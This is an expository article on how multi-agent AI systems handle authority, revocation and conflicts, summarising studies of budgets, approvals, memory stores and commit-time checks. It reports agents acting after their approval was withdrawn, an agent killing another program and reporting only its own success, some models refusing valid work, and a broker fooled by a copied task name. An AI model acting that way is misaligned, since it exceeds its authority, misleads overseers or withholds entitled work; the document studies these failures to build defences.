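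If a worker disappears, the controller can raise the epoch and recover any money the worker hadn't committed to an action. Money committed to actions whose outcome is unknown stays reserved, because the gateway may have accepted those actions before the epoch changed.

### Assumptions and tests

Zhu and Wang prove that the charges for confirmed actions, plus the highest possible charges for uncertain ones, never exceed the grant, even during a crash or partition. The proof needs nine assumptions, and the hardest to meet concern the gateway. Every protected action must pass through it, so the guarantee doesn't cover an agent with its own bank password. The gateway must accurately report which actions it accepted and what they cost. It must also be able to enforce a maximum charge, which rules out a provider that reveals the price only afterwards and can exceed any limit.

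Many outside services provide less evidence of what happened. If a service gives receipts but can't confirm that an action didn't happen, an action with an unknown outcome may stay charged against the grant forever. If the only evidence is the agent's own report, the protocol can keep the internal accounts consistent but can't show that they match what happened. Each guarantee also covers only one grant, so an issuer that mistakenly signs two $500 grants has authorized $1,000.

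Zhu and Wang used model checking, in which software examines every state that a small model of a system can reach. One model, with two units of budget and two workers, had 16,592 states, and another, for dividing and merging budgets, had 21. The checker found no violation in either, and it quickly found the overspending when they restored the timeout refund. But the larger model gives each unit exactly one location by design, so it could not have revealed a unit with two owners. The claim that no unit ever has two owners rests mainly on the written proof.

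A prototype ran the budget and the gateway as two programs, each with its own database. A separate checking program found no violations in ten test cases, which included nine forced process kills. The prototype did not transfer money between separate budget stores or merge budgets. The tests used no language model or real payment provider, and they don't show how much money would stay blocked in normal use.

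### One approval, several executions

Agents often repeat an action when they don't know whether it worked. In *Beyond Single-Use Tokens* (2026), Xu, Fan and colleagues describe a user who approves one transfer of $500. The system gives the agent a single-use token and the transfer succeeds, but the confirmation gets lost. The agent asks again, the system issues a new token for the same approval, and another $500 leaves the account, even though each token was used only once.

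Xu and colleagues tested agents based on three model families on 282 high-risk actions with unclear outcomes. In 39.8% of 10,152 runs, the agent proposed the same action again. The rate was 58% after a lost confirmation, 46% after a timeout, 31% after an ambiguous result and 24% after a handover or restart. These rates don't show how often agents duplicate payments in ordinary use, because every run had an unclear outcome. Trying again is reasonable if the first attempt failed, so the system around the agent has to make the repeat harmless.

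The CapLease system stores each approval in a permanent ledger, with the exact action and the number of times the agent may carry it out.

1. **Issue:** the ledger creates one record for the user's confirmation. If the agent asks again, it gets the same record instead of a new permission.
2. **Prepare:** before the action, one indivisible step assigns the permitted use to one worker and creates a request key. If eight workers try at once, only one succeeds.
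3. **Commit:** the ledger marks the use as complete when it receives a receipt with the same key. If the receipt doesn't arrive, the worker tries again with that key.

The single-use tokens allowed a new execution for each of the 4,036 repeated proposals, while CapLease allowed none. An ordinary server-side ledger with the same records and rules did as well as CapLease, so the protection comes from keeping a record of the approval, not from the token's form. When Xu and colleagues tested a receiving service that didn't recognise repeated keys, duplicates occurred despite the ledger.

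CapLease also has to recognise when a request repeats an earlier action in a different form. On a set of paired requests, rules written for each tool cut the share of repeats it missed from 13.9% to 0.9%. Wrongly labelling tools is more dangerous. When the researchers marked tools that make changes as read-only, 97.1% of 9,584 security cases ended in an unsafe action.

A cut-off agent can't prepare a new action in CapLease, because it can't reach the ledger. Zhu and Wang's protocol lets it continue with its own share if it can still reach the gateway. CapLease therefore suits a single $500 transfer, which needs one record that every agent consults, while Zhu and Wang's protocol suits a $500 allowance for many small purchases, which can be divided.

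### Rights that come as one unit

Suppose agents A and C may deploy version 12 of the payments software only once between them. This right can't be usefully split, so dividing authority in advance amounts to choosing a leader in advance. If A holds the right, C can't deploy during a partition, even if A has crashed. If deployment needs both agents' consent, neither can deploy during a partition.

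Sometimes changing the task makes it possible to divide the right to act. Nodes A and C can't both create invoice 1001, but they can both create invoices if A uses odd numbers and C uses even ones. This is why Bailis and colleagues' table distinguishes between choosing a particular number and choosing any unused number. The drawback is that the numbers no longer show the order of the invoices. Similarly, A could deploy version 12 to the European servers and C to the Asian ones, as long as the old and new versions can run side by side. But if version 12 changes the format of a database that all the servers share, the decision affects both regions, so one agent has to make it.

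Some rights that look like yes-or-no permissions can be counted and divided. If a company has five backups and must keep at least one, it can let agents A and C delete two each. When only two backups are left, only one can be deleted, so only one agent can hold the right to delete it.

Orders are harder to divide because their content matters. Suppose A tells warehouse staff to leave the building and C tells them to stay. A limit of one order per agent would not have prevented this contradiction, since each agent gave only one. The company could put A in charge of safety and C in charge of deliveries, but a fire near the loading bay concerns both. It could also fix the content beforehand, so that either agent must order an evacuation when the fire alarm sounds, because two identical orders to leave do no harm. For a decision that nobody foresaw, one agent needs the authority to give the order,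 and staff who can't reach that agent need someone on site who can decide.

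## Whether an AI agent stops when its authority ends

A database server is programmed to stop leading when its lease runs out, but a language model is not. Unless software around the model blocks its tool calls, an AI agent stops only if the model's context includes a sign that its authority has ended and the model responds by making no further tool calls. If the agent doesn't stop, the service that receives its action has to refuse it. Santos-Grueiro tested both kinds of protection in *Temporary Authority, Permanent Effects*.

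### Five models and a withdrawn approval

In 18 tasks, an agent had to read some records, prepare a lasting change to a service and then make the change. Its instructions allowed the change only while an approval, and the conditions it was given under, still held. As soon as the agent's first preparation or write returned, the owner withdrew the approval or changed something it depended on, such as the version of a record. Each task had two versions that differed in what the owner did, so each model did 36 runs with no signal, 36 with a notice that arrived with the result of the preparation, and 36 with a status tool it could query at any time. The service checked nothing itself, so it carried out whatever the agent sent.

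The table shows how often the agent completed its task without authority.

| Model | No signal | Notice | Status tool | Runs in which the agent used the status tool after the change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 26 of 36 | 15 of 36 | 26 of 36 | 0 of 36 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 34 of 36 | 10 of 36 | 32 of 36 | 6 of 36 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 25 of 36 | 1 of 36 | 2 of 36 | 34 of 36 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 17 of 22 | 0 of 23 | 17 of 27 | 13 of 27 |
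| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 30 of 36 | 0 of 36 | 22 of 36 | 12 of 36 |

Fable has fewer runs because Anthropic's interface refused the others under its cybersecurity rules.

Without a signal that its authority had ended, every model usually went ahead. In 22 of the 36 cases, the model could not have detected the loss of authority with any of its tools. In the other 14, rereading the records would have revealed it, but the four models with complete results still made between 8 and 13 unauthorized changes each.

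A notice reduced unauthorized changes for every model. Twelve of Qwen's 15 remaining failures happened because it sent the write along with the preparation, before any notice could arrive. The status tool helped only the models that used it. GPT queried it in almost every run, and its unauthorized completions fell from 25 to 2. Sonnet queried it in a third of its runs and improved much less.

A simpler test measured whether models would obey a notice without having to find it first. One step from the end of a task, the model read an explicit message that its authority was no longer valid and had to commit or abort. Qwen committed in 207 of 215 cases, GPT in four, and Gemma and Sonnet in none. But the other three models also aborted valid work: out of 54 valid requests, Gemma completed 25, Sonnet 22 and GPT none. GPT asked to check the authority again, which the test did not allow. In a real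 service, this caution would prevent a second leader from acting but could also leave customers with no leader.

### Old instructions in an agent's memory

An agent that obeys a notice to stop may not have that notice later. Many agents keep long-term notes in a memory system, which stores facts and returns the ones that best match a question. If agent A restarts and asks its memory system who handles withdrawals, it might get both the old instruction naming A and the new one naming C.

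Shen, Toyoda and Leung (2026), in *Revoked but Still Authoritative*, tested five such systems. They stored a revoked policy and its replacement, such as an old rule letting a single reviewer approve a software release and a newer rule forbidding this. Then they asked an ordinary question and passed the returned facts to a model, which chose between a safe and an unsafe action. They used nine scenarios and nine models, and ran each combination ten times.

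The systems failed in different ways. When the researchers wrote both records themselves and marked the old one as revoked, Graphiti still returned it by default, while mem0 returned it only after they switched off a filter. Both langmem and cognee kept only the new policy. The researchers couldn't run this test on Zep because its interface can't add a record that is already revoked. When they instead gave each system plain text stating that the policy had changed, mem0, langmem and cognee never recorded the revocation. Graphiti recorded it in four of the nine scenarios and Zep in six, but Zep doesn't pass the mark on to the application.

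In the two set-ups that returned a marked record, the old policy ranked above its replacement in every scenario, and the models took the unsafe action in 699 of 1,620 trials, or 43%. The models received the text of both policies but not the marks or dates, so they had no reliable way to choose. Telling them to disregard outdated facts lowered the rate only to 37%, while removing the marked records before the models read them lowered it to zero.

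Shen and colleagues also had three agents share one Graphiti store. The first made a decision and recorded it, and a second, acting as reviewer, searched the store with its own question. When the first agent had chosen the unsafe action, the reviewer chose it too in 341 of 354 runs, so it was not an independent check. Filtering what all three agents read from the store prevented every unsafe choice.

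The filter works less well once an agent has acted on an old policy and recorded its decision, because the store holds that decision as a new, current fact. When the researchers saved such decisions directly, 72% to 83% of later agents chose the unsafe action despite the filter. With Graphiti's normal method of taking in text, which discarded most of these decisions, 8% to 13% did. Storing an epoch number with every instruction and decision would help, because ordinary software could then leave out everything from an old epoch.

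### A check at the moment of effect

Even a model that obeys every notice can lose its authority after it last looked. Santos-Grueiro therefore proposes commit-time authorization, in which a service checks the agent's authority in the same indivisible step as making the change. For a payment, the service would check five things:

1. An approval for this exact payment is still in force.
2. The facts behind the approval still hold. For example, the account record has the same version as when someone gave the approval.
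3. Any work that had to finish first has finished.
4. The account, amount and operation in the request match the approved ones.
5. The agent is still on a valid path, which means that nobody has cancelled its task or moved the task to a newer epoch.

The last check serves the same purpose as a fencing token. The others catch requests that a token would let through, such as a request from the current leader to pay the wrong account.

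All the evidence must belong to the same approval. Suppose approval 3 covers a change to version 7 of a support ticket. Someone edits the ticket, which makes it version 8, and a manager gives approval 4 for the new version, then withdraws that approval. A service that checked each item separately would find that approval 3 is in force and that approval 4 matches the current version. It would make the change, although no approval in force covers version 8.

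Similar gaps have occurred in products in use. Santos-Grueiro collected 17 security advisories for the agent products Cursor, OpenClaw and Claude Code, all for flaws that have since been fixed. In 12, the product did something the approval didn't cover. In the other five, an approval stayed in effect after a change that should have ended it. For example, OpenClaw would run a script that someone had rewritten after the user approved it. Thirteen of the advisories concern OpenClaw, so they are weak evidence of how common the problem is in other products.

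A comparison on three small services shows why the check and the change must form one step. Of the 24 test cases, 12 were unauthorized, and all 12 went through when there was no protection. Rechecking the resource just before the write stopped only three. Combining the check and the write in one indivisible step stopped all 12 and let every authorized change through. In separate timing tests, the software that selects and checks the evidence added less than a millisecond on average to an operation of about 50 milliseconds.

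If one service holds the approvals and another makes the payments, the payment service can't check an approval and make the payment in one indivisible step. Instead, the approval service issues a reservation, a permission for one exact action that works once and soon expires. The payment service uses up the reservation in the same step as making the payment. But a reservation, like a lease, can remain valid after a revocation. In one test, the approval service issued a reservation at tick 10 that expired after tick 12. The owner revoked the approval at tick 11, but the reservation still worked through tick 12.

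A successor would therefore have to wait for any reservation held by the old leader to expire. Santos-Grueiro proves that the time between a reservation's issue and its use can't exceed its lifetime plus twice the largest clock error. If a partition cuts A off from the approval service, A also can't get new reservations, so it can do no more protected work, even if it is still the rightful leader.

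### Publishing code after the approval has gone

The same models also worked on two programming tasks, fixing old bugs in Requests, a widely used Python library. The agent had to edit the code, test it and publish it to production, where customers would use it. Its instructions included a command for checking the approval and a requirement to publish to staging, a separately approved test area, if the production approval was lost. In the runs without a signal, the owner revoked the production approval after the agent had read it.

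GPT, Fable and Sonnet each did both tasks twice under each condition. An ordinary publisher, which checked only whether someone else had changed the code in the meantime, accepted all 12 production releases whose approval had been revoked. A protected publisher, which checked the approval as it published, accepted none of the revoked releases and all 12 whose approval was still valid. None of the models ran the status command before first trying to publish. The code passed its tests in every case, so a benchmark that scored only the tests would have counted the 12 unauthorized releases as successes.

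After the protected publisher refused, the agents published to staging in 11 of the 12 runs and stopped in the remaining one. This is a good result, though the instructions had told them about staging. Qwen and Gemma rarely reached the publishing step, even with a valid approval, so their runs are little evidence either way.

The results after a refusal were less encouraging in the service tasks. In 42 cases per model, the agent could still finish its work legitimately, for instance by renewing an outdated fact. GPT did so in 30 of them, Gemma in 27, Sonnet in 16 and Qwen in 9. Fable did so in 29, every case that Anthropic's interface let it attempt.

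Sometimes a model gets no chance to stop. LangChain, a common toolkit for building agents, can pause an agent's tool call until a person approves it. When the approval arrives, LangChain carries out the call without calling the model again or rereading the records, so even a perfectly obedient model could not prevent an unauthorized change. Santos-Grueiro changed the records or the approval during this pause in 23 runs, and LangChain made 28 unauthorized changes without the check and none with it.

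### Silence during a partition

A partition leaves a stale agent in much the same position as an agent in the no-signal runs. Agent A can still pay, but the coordinating program can't notify it that C has taken over. If models behave as they did in those runs, A will usually pay.

The no-signal runs don't exactly match a partition, because an agent that queries a status tool during a partition gets no answer, a warning sign that the agents in those runs never had. A cautious agent could stop when a query times out. The study didn't test a failing status tool, so it doesn't show whether GPT would stop or would treat the timeout as a passing fault and continue. An instruction to stop after ten seconds without an answer would amount to a lease that only the model enforces.

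The study also withdrew approvals from agents that had no rival. In those cases, only one agent made each unauthorized change. In a partition, however, C has a valid instruction to do the same work, so the two agents can pay twice.

No published experiment, at least among research preprints, seems to have tested AI agents that lose contact with each other while each holds authority over the same resource. In Grötschla and colleagues' leader elections, every message arrived. A direct test would not be hard to build. Researchers could cut agent A's link to the coordinating program but keep its link to the bank, give A's task to agent C, let status queries time out, and count the runs in which both agents paid.

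### Agents that push a running task aside

*ClashBench* (Xie, Li and colleagues, 2026) provides the closest evidence on rival claims. It contains 268 cases in which an agent's new task needs something that a program is already using, such as a network port, disk space or a meeting room. The researchers confirmed that each new task worked when the resource was free and ran into trouble when it wasn't. The agent was technically able to stop the existing program, but its task didn't give it permission to do so.

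Across 17 models, the agent finished its own task and caused a task that was already running to fail in 44.5% of runs. In one run, GPT-5.5 had to start a training job and found the graphics processor in use by a program serving another model. It killed that program and reported only that the training was running. In about a third of the successful takeovers, the agent's final report mentioned neither the conflict nor what the agent had done about it. An instruction to leave existing tasks alone lowered the takeover rate, but not to zero.

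These agents had not lost contact with anything, and they could see that the other program was running. This is worrying for a failover because a successor that finds the old leader still at work may remove it without telling anyone, even if the old leader is the rightful one.

*LeaseGuard*, the system that determines whether one agent may destroy another's work, addresses this problem by recording a lease for each resource. Each lease lists the task that holds it, the person or account behind that task, an expiry time and a way to test whether the task is healthy. Agents send their operations to a broker, as in Claim Plane.

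1. The broker works out which resource the operation would affect, even if the agent uses another name for it.
2. It looks for a lease on that resource and tests whether the holder is healthy.
3. If there is no healthy holder, or if the requesting task is the holder, it carries out the operation.
4. If the operation would only slow the holder down, the broker carries it out within a limit.
5. If the operation would destroy the holder's work, the broker refuses unless the agent has an override, a permission to displace this holder once. Where it can, it suggests an alternative, such as another port.

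The main test used 60 conflicts and two small models, Qwen3 0.6B and Granite 3.3 2B, which chose operations from a fixed list. Pooling the two models gives these results:

| Protection | Healthy task displaced | New task completed | New task completed and old one unharmed |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 87.5% | 98.3% | 10.8% |
| Instruction to preserve existing tasks | 73.3% | 95.0% | 21.7% |
| Ban on destructive operations | 0% | 10.8% | 10.8% |
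| Lock that admits one request at a time | 87.5% | 98.3% | 10.8% |
| LeaseGuard | 0% | 91.7% | 91.7% |

The ban protected existing tasks mostly by preventing new work. LeaseGuard avoided this because the models could use its suggestions. They tried a suggestion in 81 of the 120 runs and completed the new task in 73 of those. The lock made no difference because it controlled when a request could go ahead, but not whether the agent had the right to displace another task.

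Results from models this small are weak evidence of what stronger models would do. The zero in the first column depends less on the model, because the broker refuses the operation whichever model sends it. As with Claim Plane, the protection fails if an agent can bypass the broker.

The broker also has to identify the holder correctly. An early version compared only task names, so an agent could take over a resource by using the holder's task name. The later version also compares the person or account behind the task. Split-brain can still occur if two copies of A have the same task name and account, because both count as the holder.

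### How many of these failures are concurrency faults

*Multi-Agent Systems Have a Distributed Systems Problem* (Meiklejohn, 2026) describes two copies of Claude Code working on one app. Each created a database change numbered 267. The two files had the same name but different contents, and the second silently replaced the first. Meiklejohn recognised this as a lost update, a fault that database designers have dealt with since the 1970s.

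Yang, Li and colleagues (2026) argue in *Position*, a paper for the machine-learning conference ICML, that many failures in groups of agents are faults of this kind. In their main example, one agent reads a file of shared functions, and while it is writing code that uses one of them, another agent renames that function. Both agents did their own work correctly, but the program no longer runs. Database programs have the same problem, but slow models make it worse because what an agent has read has more time to go out of date.

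In a system called CAID, agents that worked in separate copies of the code and then merged the results scored 63.3%, against 55.5% for agents that shared one copy. A single agent scored 57.2%, so adding agents helped only when they worked in separate copies.

Some of the other evidence depends on how one labels a failure. Yang and colleagues cite a benchmark in which 29.9% of failures were failures to reach consensus, which they attribute to agents holding conflicting states at the same time. But the voting experiments showed that agents can disagree even when they read the same up-to-date information.

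One way to sort these failures is by whether they would disappear if the agents worked one after another. Yang and colleagues take a similar standard from databases, where the result of simultaneous work should match the result of doing the tasks one at a time in some order. Working in turn would have prevented the two files numbered 267, since the second agent would have seen the first file and chosen 268. It would also have prevented the failure with the renamed function. But Meiklejohn also saw an agent "fix" a bug by undoing a change that another agent had made on purpose, and an agent that started work a day later could have done the same. GPT-5.5 killed the other program knowing it was running, so putting the two tasks in order would not have saved that program.

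For failures that pass the test, the database remedies can work well on agents. *CoAgent* (2026) lets agents work at the same time and notifies each one when another agent's change may affect its work. The agent then decides whether the change matters and redoes only the affected part. On ten high-conflict task sets, correctness stayed within 5% of that achieved by running the agents one at a time, and the agents worked 1.4 times as fast. With DeepSeek v4 flash, a low-cost model, agents misjudged whether a notification mattered in 5% of trials. The method needs a working link, though, because a partition would block the notifications.

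Some assumptions of distributed systems research don't hold for language models. According to *Language Model Teams as Distributed Systems* (2026), agents exchange messages in ordinary language, which can be ambiguous, and they may fail by misunderstanding instead of crashing. Meiklejohn says it is an open question how far the known techniques apply to them.

Yang and colleagues are convincing about agents that edit the same files, and they limit their claim to groups whose agents can change shared information. They answer four objections, including that better models will solve the problem and that existing database tools already solve it. None concerns agents that have conflicting goals or take orders from different people.

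### Two valid orders that conflict

Suppose one agent shuts down spare servers to cut costs, and another starts them again to keep responses fast. They could go on like this all day, even though each reads the current state before it acts and neither overwrites the other's work by accident. Making them take turns wouldn't help, because someone still has to decide how much speed is worth paying for.

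The same difficulty arises when agents act for different principals (the people or organisations whose orders they carry out). Suppose a company's payments manager tells agent A to pay a supplier today, and its fraud officer tells agent C to block all payments to that supplier. Both orders are genuine, and the agents can reach each other. A vote between the agents wouldn't help, because they have no authority to settle a dispute between their managers. An epoch number wouldn't help either, because the more recent order isn't necessarily the one that should take priority.

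Commit-time authorization covers part of this. The service's policy has to list whose approval counts for each kind of action, so a company can give the fraud officer control over blocks and the payments manager control over payments. But Santos-Grueiro's guarantee doesn't cover the choice between authorized actions. If the policy treats both orders as valid, the service accepts whichever arrives. *LeaseGuard*'s override has a similar limit. It records that someone with the right to do so has let one task displace another, but that person has to decide first.

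The remedy is a rule about whose instruction prevails, for example that a block from the fraud officer overrides any payment order, with a named person to decide cases the rule doesn't cover. The database that releases the payments should apply the rule, so that it can refuse A's order even if A never receives the block. But if a partition keeps the block from reaching the database, the payment goes through. The company could guard against this by requiring a recent clearance from the fraud officer for every large payment, but a partition would then hold up legitimate payments too, once the last clearance expired.
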